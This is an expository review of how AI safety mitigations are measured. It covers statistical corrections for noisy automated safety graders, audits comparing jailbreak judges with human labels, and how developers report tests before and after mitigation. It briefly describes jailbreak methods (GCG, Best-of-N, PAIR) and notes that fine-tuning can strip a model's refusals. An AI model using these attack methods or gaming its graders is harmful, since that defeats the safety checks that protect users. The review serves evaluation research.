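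A corrected rate is negative whenever the reported rate is below the estimated false-alarm rate. With a specificity of 0.9, a flawless system has an expected reported rate of 10 percent, and in about half of all tests the reported rate will fall below that by chance. A reported rate of 8.5 percent gives a corrected rate of −1.9 percent. Lee and colleagues cut their intervals off at 0 and 1, which is reasonable for small negative values like this one.

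A large negative value deserves more attention because, as Edwards and colleagues point out, an impossible estimate may mean that the validation data do not carry over to the main study. For example, if a mitigation replaces rambling answers with short refusals, the grader may raise far fewer false alarms than before. A reported rate of 3 percent would then give a corrected rate of about −9 percent under the old calibration. A developer who rounds this up to zero publishes a perfect score and discards the evidence that the calibration is out of date.

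Regulators may only need to know whether a failure rate is below some limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert the limit into the corresponding reported rate, then subtract a margin for sampling and calibration error. With the grader above, a limit of 5 percent corresponds to a reported rate of 14 percent. With 10,000 graded outputs and the same 200 calibration labels, the margin is 4.7 points if the regulator accepts a 5 percent chance of passing an unsafe system. A system would then need to score below 9.3 percent to pass. Even a flawless system would usually fail, since its expected score is 10 percent. Feng and colleagues also caution that their approximations may be less precise when failures are rare, as they are after a successful mitigation.

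### More efficient estimators

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) takes the grader's rate on the large test and adds the average difference between human and grader labels in the calibration set. It doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the grader flags 6.8 percent of the large test. In a calibration set of 500 outputs from the same system, people find 50 unsafe outputs and the grader flags 34. The difference is 16 in 500, or 3.2 percentage points, so the estimated unsafe rate is 10 percent.

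A refinement called PPI++ starts from the rate that people found in the calibration set. It adds λ times the difference between the grader's rate on the large test and its rate on the calibration set. The analyst picks the λ that gives the lowest variance. For a poor grader, λ is close to zero, and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. The Rogan-Gladen correction instead divides by J, which is close to zero for a poor grader, so it magnifies every error.

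Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared these methods in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They proved that, for yes-or-no labels and large samples, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any standard estimator can be. Maximum likelihood matches it, plain PPI is less precise, and Rogan-Gladen is the least precise. In simulations with sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

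They also tried the methods on people's votes between two chatbots' answers, using 10 percent of the votes for calibration. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 90 percent intervals were on average 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan-Gladen. The graders were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, and each calibration set had only 40 to 50 votes. PPI++ would have a smaller advantage with a good safety grader.

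The ranking assumes that the calibration set is a random sample of the outputs under test. Lee and colleagues show that when the share of positives differs between the two sets, Rogan-Gladen remains unbiased given enough calibration labels, but PPI does not. The share may differ in safety work because unsafe outputs are rare, and a developer may deliberately collect extra ones for calibration. Rogan-Gladen still requires the grader's sensitivity and specificity to be the same in both sets. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that differences in length, style or type of prompt could change them.

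### When the mitigation changes the grader's errors

A mitigation might halve the true unsafe rate, from 20 to 10 percent, but also change the style of the model's unsafe answers, so that the grader's sensitivity drops from 0.9 to 0.5 while its specificity stays at 0.98. In 1,000 outputs before the mitigation, the grader correctly flags 180 of the 200 unsafe ones and wrongly flags 16 safe ones. In 1,000 outputs afterwards, it correctly flags 50 of the 100 unsafe ones and wrongly flags 18 safe ones.

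| | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| Reported rate | 19.6% | 6.8% | 65% |
| Corrected with the old calibration | 20% | 5.5% | 73% |
| Corrected with fresh calibration | 20% | 10% | 50% |

Correcting with the old calibration makes the comparison worse because the raw figures contained two errors that partly offset each other. False alarms made the fall look smaller, and the grader's lost sensitivity made it look larger. The correction removes the effect of the false alarms but still uses a sensitivity of 0.9, so the corrected figures overstate the fall.

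Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the size of this error for any two models that share one calibration set. With unsafe outputs as positives, the corrected rate for the new model is wrong by

[t × (change in Se) − (1 − t) × (change in Sp)] / (old Se + old Sp − 1)

In the table, this is 0.1 × (−0.4)/0.88, or −4.5 points. When the unsafe rate is low, the specificity term dominates. If the true rate after a fix is 1 percent and specificity falls from 0.98 to 0.96, the old calibration gives an estimate of 3.25 percent. Because of the division by J, the same mismatch causes a larger error when the grader is poor.

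Fiedler tested shared calibration on a benchmark of multiple-choice questions with known answers. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions, and a larger model, Mistral Large, judged whether each one's reasoning led to the right answer. Fiedler treated Qwen as the existing model, with human labels, and Gemma as a challenger without any. On biology, Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. It appeared 12.7 points less accurate in the raw grades, and 33 points less accurate after the Rogan-Gladen correction based on Qwen's labels (95 percent interval, 19 to 49). Mistral Large had accepted 99 percent of Qwen's correct answers but only 75 percent of Gemma's.

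This is an extreme case, since J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma, and most developers would hesitate to use such a grader. The task was also unlike a safety test. The error is still instructive because the interval looked narrow but lay entirely on the wrong side of zero. On mathematics, where the grader was better and the two models were nearly tied, the shared correction again put Gemma significantly behind.

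Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference in J and its confidence interval, as a warning sign. But a difference of zero does not justify shared calibration. In the example of Chouldechova and colleagues, J is 0.6 for both systems because the loss of sensitivity equals the gain in specificity. If a developer corrected the second system's rate with the first system's calibration, the result would be 27 percent when the true rate is 50 percent. Developers should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

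A fall in sensitivity from 0.9 to 0.5 is large, but changes in style do affect some graders. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite answers as stories, and people's safety labels stayed the same. One grader's sensitivity fell from 0.88 to 0.64, while another's rose slightly. The test included only 50 unsafe answers, and few mitigations would make a chatbot tell stories. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) added fixed text around unchanged replies, and most of its eight graders were barely affected. A developer still can't assume that its own grader is stable.

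Refusal training may be more likely to mislead graders than other changes of style. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) notes that models commonly apologise when they refuse, so apologies tend to accompany safe answers. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that apologetic language and similar surface features could flip up to 98 percent of graders' safety preferences. If training makes a model apologise more but not refuse more often, a grader swayed by apologies could record an improvement that never happened.

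An output filter can lower the grader's sensitivity even when the style of the answers doesn't change. Suppose a company uses the same classifier to filter its chatbot's answers and to grade its tests. If 200 of every 1,000 answers are unsafe before filtering and the classifier's sensitivity is 0.9, the filter blocks 180 of the unsafe answers. The other 20 reach the user, and the grader misses them too. The reported rate is therefore zero, although the true rate is 2 percent. Grading with a different classifier would help only to the extent that it catches unsafe answers the filter misses.

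A grader's specificity can change too. *SARSteer* (2025) presents a way to steer audio models towards refusing harmful requests. To check the grader, people labelled 500 outputs without knowing which defence, if any, had produced them. The grader had wrongly flagged 43 safe outputs and missed 3 unsafe ones, so the paper concludes that it has, if anything, underestimated the improvement.

That follows if the false-alarm rate was the same with and without the defence, but the published counts pool all the outputs. The paper also explains that the grader reacted to a response's topic. A plain refusal contains less about the topic than a full answer does, so the defence may have removed false alarms along with real failures. If specificity rose from 0.86 to 0.98 while the true failure rate fell from 10 to 5 percent, a grader with a sensitivity of 0.98 would report a 70 percent reduction. Separate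 counts for each condition would show whether the false-alarm rate changed, and the human labels needed to produce them already exist.

### The cost of fresh labels

A developer can test a new grader with little effort by running it on outputs that people have already labelled. But when the developer changes the model, people have to label some of the new outputs before anyone can know how the grader performs on them. The only safe default is therefore to calibrate the grader again after each mitigation. Chouldechova and colleagues likewise want testers to report grader performance separately for each system.

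Calibrating the grader separately for each model does not have to take more labels in total. In Fiedler's biology test, the shared correction used labels for 239 of Qwen's answers. PPI++, with the same number of labels split evenly between Qwen and Gemma, put Gemma ahead by 15 points, which overstated the gap but put the right model ahead. Once a developer has shown that a grader's error rates are stable across several versions of a model, Fiedler considers it reasonable to share calibration in later evaluations. The error rates would still need to be checked after a new mitigation that changes the model's style.

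The number of labels needed depends mostly on the grader's specificity. In the first worked example, estimating the rate after the fix to within one percentage point would take about 5,300 labelled safe outputs. If the grader's specificity were 0.99, it would take about 470. Spending money on a grader with fewer false alarms can therefore greatly reduce the labelling needed.

Measuring sensitivity is harder because it requires unsafe outputs, and a successful mitigation makes these scarce. At a true rate of 1 percent, people would have to read about 10,000 random outputs to find 100 unsafe ones. A better plan is to label the outputs that the grader flags and a random sample of the rest, then weight the results by the number of outputs in each group. Labeling only the flagged outputs would miss the unsafe ones that the grader passed. In the second worked case, the grader flags 68 of every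 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are unsafe, and another 50 unsafe outputs are among the 932 it passes.

If people are going to label outputs anyway, a developer might do better to use those labels alone. Lee and colleagues worked out when the Rogan-Gladen correction gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels used directly. For a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9, it does so only if the false-alarm rate is below about 6.4 percent when the true unsafe rate is 10 percent, and below about 0.7 percent when it is 1 percent. None of the seven graders they tried on chatbot comparisons met this condition, although one did on an easier benchmark. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) measured sensitivities from 0.06 to 0.97 among four safety graders.

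In large samples, PPI++ is at least as precise as the human labels alone. In the second worked case, with unlimited graded outputs, each human label used with PPI++ is as informative as 4.7 labels used alone before the mitigation, but only 1.5 after it. At that point, Rogan-Gladen with fresh calibration would have about twice the variance of counting the unsafe outputs that people found. A developer should therefore plan for more human labels after a mitigation than before it, and can use the first few hundred to decide whether to keep using the grader.

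All these corrections assume the human labels are correct. Lee et al. and Feng et al. both list disagreement between people as an open problem, and it is probably worst for contested categories such as hate speech. If labellers apply the policy more leniently to a polite, apologetic answer, fresh calibration will carry their error into the corrected rate. Hiding which version produced each output, as in the SARSteer check, prevents labellers from favouring the new version on purpose, but the style of the answer may still influence them.

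## Experiments that check automated graders against people

Researchers measure a grader's sensitivity and specificity by having people label the same outputs. Published results vary widely. In some studies, the grader agrees with people about as often as people agree with one another, but one large audit found accuracy close to that of a coin flip. Much of the difference comes from which outputs people labelled and what the grader had to decide.

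### The "coin flip" audit

The large audit is *A Coin Flip for Safety*, published in March 2026. Its team drew 100 harmful requests at random from the 400 in HarmBench and put them to four open models: Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 32B. It prompted them in five ways:

- Direct prompting repeats the plain request many times.
- GCG adds a string of characters to the request and adjusts it until the model is likely to start complying.
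- GCG-REINFORCE does the same, but uses a grader's scores to guide the adjustments.
- Best-of-N makes random changes to the characters of the request, up to 10,000 times, and keeps the output that a grader scores as most harmful.
- PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request in light of the first model's answers.

People then labelled 6,642 outputs from 1 (an explained refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 and above counting as harmful. The team labelled 2,370 of these itself. Hired labellers, who had passed a short quiz, did the rest. When the team reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments, it agreed with 95 percent of their verdicts on whether the output was harmful.

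The team compared the labels with the verdicts of four graders, Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3, on 2,746 outputs. Half the outputs for each combination of model and prompting method were harmful, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The graders' average accuracy was only slightly higher, and the paper reports it as 57 percent in one place and 53 percent in another.

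Grading accuracy depended on the combination of model and prompting method. With direct prompting, the HarmBench classifier correctly graded 45 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's outputs and 58 percent of Gemma 27B's. Overall, smaller models' outputs were slightly harder to grade. Accuracy also varied by topic and between individual requests. It averaged 70 percent on the 41 requests that were easiest to grade, but this figure is somewhat inflated because the team selected those requests using the graders' accuracy on the same data.

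Changing the score at which a grader calls an output harmful would not have helped much. On Llama 3.1 8B's outputs, JailJudge scored a random harmful output above a random harmless one between 48 and 64 percent of the time, depending on the attack, and guessing would give 50 percent. Combining graders did not solve the problem either, because they tended to fail on the same outputs. One grader was right 54 percent of the time overall, but only 17 percent of the time when the other three were all wrong. If the graders' mistakes had been independent, its accuracy would have stayed near 54 percent.

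Repeated tries give a grader more chances to raise a false alarm, especially with Best-of-N, which keeps whichever of up to 10,000 outputs scores highest. In one of the paper's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest once the team multiplied each method's rate by the grader's precision. The paper recommends collecting several flagged outputs for each request before counting a success. This works if false alarms are scattered across requests, but less well if the grader repeats the same mistake on the same request.

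### What the coin flip describes

The paper's headline is too broad because of how the team chose the outputs for people to grade. To save labour, the team first ran a fifth automated grader, StrongREJECT, on every output and gave people only the ones it flagged. This removed the plain refusals, which make up most of what an attack produces and are easy to grade. It also removed any harmful output that StrongREJECT missed, so the audit can't measure how many harmful outputs all the graders miss. StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged the safe outputs that remained, so similar graders were more likely to flag them too.

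Suppose an attack produces 1,000 outputs, of which 900 are plain refusals, 50 are harmful and 50 are harmless but look harmful. A grader that recognises every refusal and labels the rest at random is right about 95 percent of the time overall, but only half the time on the 100 difficult outputs. The audit measured something close to accuracy on the difficult outputs. That accuracy still matters, because the unsafe rate depends on these outputs. In this example, the grader flags 50 outputs, half of them wrongly, and misses 25 harmful ones.

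The paper's label counts and percentages also don't match. It reports 1,437 outputs as harmful (78 percent) and 5,205 as harmless (22 percent), but 1,437 is 22 percent of the 6,642 total. The percentages are probably swapped, since the paper also states that the number of outputs falls as the harm score rises. If so, almost four in five of the outputs that StrongREJECT flagged were harmless, which would support the paper's warning about inflated attack success rates more strongly than the coin-flip figure does.

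Some of the disagreement may come from the definition of harm. The labellers counted an answer as harmful if it complied with the request, even if its instructions would not work. A grader that correctly applied a different definition would appear inaccurate when compared against these labels.

### Where graders and people agree

Studies that find good agreement usually report Cohen's kappa (κ), which measures agreement beyond chance. If two raters agree on a share pₒ of items, and would agree on a share pₑ by chance given how often each uses every label, then

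κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Two raters who each call 90 percent of outputs safe will agree on 82 percent by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). If they agree on 90 percent, Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.44.

In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Two automated graders, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, scored the working and the final answer from 1 to 5 on each of twenty safety principles, with 4 and above counting as unsafe. Three people scored 80 of the same texts. Agreement between the graders and the people, measured by κ, was 0.71 for the working and 0.74 for the answers. The people agreed with one another slightly less, at 0.62 and 0.68.

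This was an easier test than the audit. The sample was a balanced mix of safe and unsafe texts, whereas the audit used only outputs that a grader had already flagged. Each text also received twenty scores, many of them on principles that had little to do with it. Raters can often agree on these just by recognising, for example, that a question about poison raises no copyright issue. Because the 1,600 scores come from only 80 texts, the κ values are also less certain than they would be with 1,600 independent scores.

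The highest agreement comes from a different kind of task, in which the grader did not have to decide whether anything was harmful. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, asked five open models harmful questions, sometimes supplying a Wikipedia article that contained the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 then checked whether each response gave the information in a reference answer. On 100 responses, its κ with two human annotators was 0.92 and 0.90.

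Agreement was lower when Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to classify why a model had refused, with a κ of 0.71 for one annotator and 0.73 for the other. In almost every disagreement, the annotators thought the response wasn't a refusal. For example, one model apologised for not having the right documents and then gave an informative answer. Counting such answers as refusals could make refusal training look more effective than it was.

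The study used three specialised safety graders to label harm and did not check them against people. The graders' κ with one another ranged from 0.47 to 0.66. They flagged similar shares of all responses (14 percent for Llama Guard 3, 17 percent for ShieldGemma and 20 percent for WildGuard), but their rates differed widely on some topics. ShieldGemma flagged 0.2 percent of responses about fraud, while the other two flagged 15 and 16 percent. Llama Guard flagged 4 percent of responses about biological weapons, while the others flagged 17 and 21 percent, though that category had only five questions.

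ShieldGemma's four policies cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, none of which clearly includes fraud. A developer that used ShieldGemma to test a new safeguard against fraud would find almost no violations either before or after adding the safeguard.

### Regulated advice and other languages

General-purpose models used as graders also disagree more on some topics than on others. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six such models 356 questions in English, each with an answer written by GPT-4o mini. In 300 of the questions, the user asked for advice or a decision, such as a credit score estimate, in a regulated area. The other 56 concerned violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects. The graders judged whether each answer was safe, and whether it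 refused, helped, explained itself, gave warnings or showed cultural sensitivity.

The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles κ but works for more than two raters. Alpha for safety verdicts was 0.60 for the violence group and −0.04 for regulated advice, where agreement was no better than chance. Pairs of graders still gave the same verdict on regulated advice 74 percent of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of these answers unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice, while the other graders mostly accepted them. If five graders labelled everything safe and one labelled everything unsafe, 10 of the 15 possible pairs would always agree, even though no grader distinguished between answers.

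Haiku's verdicts may reflect a stricter policy rather than a mistake. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no human labels, so their results cannot show which grader was right. Human labels would settle this only if the labellers had been told whether the policy allows such advice. Alpha was about 0.9 on the more concrete question of whether an answer in the violence group was a refusal.

In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) checked an automated grader against people in twelve South Asian languages. Native speakers translated 500 prompts on subjects such as caste, religion, health and politics. GPT-4o labelled 60,000 outputs from ten models as safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous, and eighteen bilingual annotators labelled 3,000 of them. Agreement (κ) averaged 0.64 across the prompt categories, ranging from 0.56 on deliberately tricky prompts to 0.71 on harmful instructions. By language,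 it ranged from 0.57 in Nepali to 0.69 in Hindi. The definition of "safe" included appropriate refusals, so a plain refusal could fit both "safe" and "refusal", and some of the disagreement may therefore be harmless.

Errors on this scale weaken the study's most striking result. When a model received the same prompt in all twelve languages, GPT-4o gave the twelve outputs the same label only 12.8 percent of the time. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri conclude that safety training does not carry over reliably between languages. But with this mix of labels, a κ of 0.64 means that GPT-4o and the annotators agreed on roughly 76 percent of outputs. If all twelve outputs deserved the same label, and GPT-4o independently labeled each one correctly with a probability of 0.76, all the labels would match only about 4 percent of the time. Real errors cluster on difficult prompts, so the expected figure would be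 higher. Still, the 12.8 percent figure reflects both differences between languages and grader mistakes, and separating them would require more human labels.

*IndicSafeEval* (2026) found better agreement in three of the same languages, Hindi, Bengali and Marathi, with κ between 0.81 and 0.84 when the grader and annotator chose between safe and unsafe. Agreement was lower when they used a five-point severity scale. These three languages were also among those where GPT-4o agreed best with people in *IndicSafe*. A developer therefore can't assume that a grader validated in Hindi will do equally well in Nepali.

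### Error rates with the wrong denominator

A paper can misreport how often its grader was wrong even when people have labelled the outputs. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) sent harmful requests in English and Hausa, a West African language, to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the 1,440 responses, and two experts labelled 270 of them. The grader matched the human labels on 234, missed 26 violations and wrongly flagged about 10 other responses.

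The paper reports a false negative rate of 9.6 percent and a false positive rate of 3.7 percent, but it divides both kinds of error by all 270 responses. The standard rates divide misses by the number of unsafe responses and false alarms by the number of safe ones. The reported precision of 94.4 percent implies that about 193 responses were unsafe and 77 were safe, so the grader missed about 13 percent of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged about 13 percent of the safe ones.

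The false-alarm rate is the more important correction when measuring a mitigation. Most responses in this test were unsafe, so misses outnumbered false alarms, and Said and Sani reasonably treat their 64.8 percent attack success rate as a lower bound. If a developer then cut the true rate to 5 percent, the grader would be expected to flag about 8 percent of responses with the published error rates and about 17 percent with the recalculated ones. With the recalculated rates, most of the flagged responses would be safe.

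The paper also reports a κ of 0.69 for agreement between its two experts. But the counts above give the same κ for agreement between the grader and the human labels, so the figure may be mislabelled. If so, the paper does not report how well the experts agreed.

*IndicSafe* also reports the grader's errors as percentages of all outputs, rather than of the unsafe or harmless ones. In a sample of 400 outputs, GPT-4o labelled 33 unsafe ones as safe (8.25 percent) and 15 harmless ones as unsafe (3.8 percent). Across the whole study, it labelled 18.7 percent of outputs unsafe. If that share was the same in the sample, about 93 of the 400 outputs were truly unsafe, and GPT-4o missed more than a third of them.

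Said and Sani also suspected that their Gemini grader favoured a Gemini model. On 150 responses, the Gemini grader and GPT-4o gave Claude the same safety rate, but the Gemini grader rated 26 percent of Gemini 3 Pro's responses safe, while GPT-4o rated 18 percent of them safe. If the 150 were split evenly among the three models, that gap is only four responses. This is weak evidence of bias, but such a bias would matter to a developer that grades its own models with a model from the same family.

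### How tone and wording move the verdict

A grader can agree with people for the wrong reasons. If 80 percent of the safe answers in a labelled set contain an apology, for example, the set cannot be used to tell a grader that recognises safety from one that has learned to look for "I am sorry", as *Safer or Luckier?* points out.

To test this, the paper gave eleven graders an answer and a copy of it that opened with an apology for being unable to respond. The harmful content was identical, so the right verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo favoured the apologetic copy almost every time, which is the source of the often-quoted 98 percent figure. Command R tended to favour the original, while Command R Plus nearly always judged the two a tie.

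A second experiment was closer to normal use. The graders compared answers from two different models, and the researchers added the apology to all the answers from one of them. This changed that model's win rate by more than 2 percentage points with nine of the eleven graders, and by 15 points at most. The order of the answers sometimes had a larger effect, changing Claude 3 Haiku's results by 29 points. Graders that agreed more with people were not necessarily more resistant to these effects.

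All eleven graders date from 2024 or earlier, and they chose between two answers, whereas an unsafe rate normally comes from labelling one answer at a time. The experiments give developers good reason to test their own graders with added apologies, but they don't show how much an apology would change the unsafe rate that a current grader reports.

Disclaimers may also keep harmful responses from being flagged. Indira Saravanan and Fraser read responses that contained the dangerous information but had not been flagged as harmful, and found that one common type presented the information as purely educational. In one, Ministral 3 8B added such a disclaimer and then described propaganda techniques in detail.

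Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested whether ordinary rewording changes graders' safety verdicts. They had GPT-4o mini rewrite each answer on regulated advice in ten ways, for example by making it more formal or moving its conclusion to the end. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same verdict in 78 percent of comparisons between versions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 85 percent. The other four graders stayed above 97 percent, but they gave nearly every answer the same label, which left little room for inconsistency. Some rewrites made the answer's endorsement stronger or weaker, which could justify a different verdict.

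A mitigation can also lower the unsafe rate by making the output worse. Li and colleagues tried to make models safer by adjusting their internal activity as the models generated text. On 20 prompts, one setting cut a small model's unsafe rate from 80 to 15 percent, a larger drop than the setting they eventually chose produced. But when they read the outputs, they found repetitive and off-topic text. The grader may have correctly labeled this text harmless, but the unsafe rate alone would not have shown that the model had become less useful.

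Rewording a grader's instructions can also change its results. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote twelve versions of the instructions, all with the same definition of harm, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 use each to grade the same answers from six models. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers graded harmful ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 percent depending on the version, while GPT-4.1's stayed between 3.2 and 5.2 percent. Versions that called the grader a "seasoned content safety specialist" led to stricter grading than those that called it a "senior AI safety evaluator".

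Most of this variation came from copyright. Requests to reproduce protected text make up a quarter of HarmBench, and their harmful rate moved by almost 40 points, enough to shift the overall rate by about 10. No other category moved by more than 5.4 points, but the rate for chemical and biological requests moved by 4.3 points around an average of 5.5 percent, and a developer could easily mistake a change of that size for the effect of a mitigation. Zhang had no human labels and does not claim that any version was the most accurate. Developers can avoid this problem in before-and-after comparisons by keeping the grading instructions fixed, or by regrading the old outputs whenever the instructions change.

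### When the labellers disagree

All these checks treat human labels as the standard, but people also disagree with one another about safety. The table compares the grader's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another in four studies. One of them, *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), had six people and a grader decide whether responses broke rules against undesirable AI behaviour.

| Study | What the raters decided | κ, grader and people | κ, people with one another |
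|---|---|---|---|
| Indira Saravanan and Fraser | Whether a response matches a reference answer | 0.90–0.92 | 0.94 |
| Indira Saravanan and Fraser | Why a model refused | 0.71–0.73 | 0.86 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Whether a response breaks a given rule | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Li and colleagues | Whether a final answer is unsafe | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri | Safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous | 0.64 | 0.67 |

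The same κ of about 0.7 between a grader and people can leave different amounts of room for improvement, depending on how well people agree with one another. In classifying refusals, people agreed with one another much more than with the grader, so the grader had clear room to improve. In judging whether an answer was unsafe, the grader agreed with people at least as well as they agreed with one another, so a better grader might not have scored much higher. The grader's judgments could still be wrong, since graders and people can make the same mistakes.

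Disagreement is greater when the labels depend on values. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), two graduate students rated how strongly 100 responses endorsed limits on rights, on a five-point scale. They gave the same score to 56 percent of the responses (κ = 0.43) and were usually within one point of each other. The grader, GPT-4.1, matched one student on 80 percent of responses and the other on 62 percent, so its apparent accuracy would have depended on which student did the labelling if the study had used only one.

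Expertise may also matter. *PsychoSafe* (2026) had two people rate the psychological quality of 50 refusals. The automated grader scored the refusals higher than both people did. On one criterion, its scores were 0.94 points higher than those of the rater trained in psychology and 0.56 points higher than the other rater's. With only one rater of each kind, this difference could come from the individuals rather than their training. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of AI graders gave conflicting labels to 10 to 20 percent of samples in BeaverTails, a public AI safety dataset. It argues from earlier studies that people would probably conflict more often, but did not test this.

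Human labelling errors distort a grader's measured performance most when unsafe outputs are rare, as they should be after a successful mitigation. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 outputs are unsafe and a perfect grader flags only those 10. A careful labeller also finds all 10 but wrongly marks 2 percent of the safe outputs as unsafe, which adds about 20. Judged against these labels, the grader appears to miss about 20 of 30 unsafe outputs, so its measured sensitivity is only about 33 percent.

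A second person who independently reviewed those 30 outputs, with the same low error rate, would remove nearly all the mistakes. This takes little work, but it only corrects careless errors. If both people think the policy forbids something that its writers meant to allow, the second reviewer will repeat the first one's mistake, and the developer has to clarify the policy before collecting more labels.

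## Which version of the system companies test

An unsafe rate describes only the configuration that the company tested, even when the prompts are representative and the grader is accurate. In March 2025, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, reviewed what six companies had published about the safety of their 2024 models and found that companies rarely tested a model both with and without its mitigations. Current system cards are clearer about which version the company tested, but the version often changes from one test to the next.

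### Reports on the models of 2024

OpenAI's reporting was the most complete. Its system card for o1 gave scores and methods for the model before and after mitigation on tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic tested the dangerous capabilities of Claude 3 and 3.5 on a "low-refusal" version, without saying how often such a version refuses. It stated whether the models had crossed certain thresholds, but published no results for the version with safeguards.

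Google tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities only after mitigation. It said the model refused more often than its predecessors but did not give a refusal rate. Bowen and colleagues found this especially worrying because Google let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 on any data they liked, which makes it easy to remove a model's refusals. Google's published tests did not cover a version with its refusals removed.

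Meta publicly described its weapons tests on Llama 3.1 in one sentence, which reported no "meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities" and did not specify which version Meta had tested. In a separate cybersecurity study, Meta tested models "without guardrails" that still refused some requests. Refusals can make a model look less capable than it is, because a refused task counts as a failure. Alibaba published a brief test showing that Qwen-2 rarely complied with requests about crime, fraud, pornography and privacy. DeepSeek published no safety evaluation of DeepSeek-V3.

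Outside evaluators couldn't fill these gaps. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, and the UK's AI Safety Institute mostly accessed the models through an API, with the mitigations in place.

Reporting was still uneven a year later. Fortune (2025) reported in April 2025 that Google had not yet published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although a spokesperson said the company had tested the model before release. By July, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) credited Anthropic with more than ten chemical and biological evaluations of Claude Opus 4, and Google with a moderately detailed account of Gemini 2.5 Pro. It found none for DeepSeek R1.

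### Capability and refusal together

Bowen and colleagues want both kinds of result because the right decision about a release depends on the combination:

- If a model has no dangerous capabilities and reliably refuses harmful requests, the developer can probably offer it through an API and even publish its weights, since someone who removed the refusals would gain little.
- If it has no dangerous capabilities but refuses poorly, release may still be safe. The developer needs better safeguards before it builds a more capable successor.
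- If it has dangerous capabilities but refuses reliably, an API with suitable restrictions may be safe. The developer should keep the weights secret, protect them from theft, and have very reliable safeguards before it lets customers fine-tune the model.
- If it has dangerous capabilities and refuses poorly, the developer should strengthen the safeguards before any release.

Testers can try only the attacks they know about, and people keep inventing new ones. Bowen and colleagues therefore treat a post-mitigation result as a lower bound on the harm an attacker could cause. The bound applies to determined attackers, not ordinary users, and holds only if the grader's false alarms have not inflated the measured rate.

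The pre-mitigation result is a lower bound too, because testers may not find the prompts or tools that bring out all of a model's abilities. Subtracting one result from the other is therefore risky. Suppose a model without safeguards completes 60 percent of a set of dangerous tasks, and attackers can get the version with safeguards to complete only 5 percent. The mitigation seems to have removed 55 percentage points. But the actual reduction is only 20 points if better prompting would have raised the first figure to 70 and an undiscovered jailbreak would have raised the second to 50.

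### A trial on four models

Bowen and colleagues tested o1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to show how the two results work together. They had no access to unmitigated versions, so they estimated capability from about 400 multiple-choice questions in WMDP-Chem, a public test of chemistry knowledge that could help with weapons. The questions are mild enough that the released models almost never refused them. Separately, fine-tuning Llama 3 models to remove most of their refusals did not change their accuracy on these questions, which supports using the questions as a substitute for testing unmitigated versions.

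To measure refusals, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that the safety classifier Llama Guard labelled unsafe. They scored the answers with StrongREJECT, the automated grader also used in the "coin flip" audit.

| Model | Accuracy on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
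| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) set the limits at 60 percent accuracy and 20 percent compliance in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a summary of the work, and describe these limits as arbitrary. By these limits, GPT-4o was dangerous and poorly protected, o1 was dangerous but well protected, and the other two were acceptable on both counts. If the accuracy limit were 80 percent, none of the four would count as dangerous, so the trial is more informative about the method than about the models.

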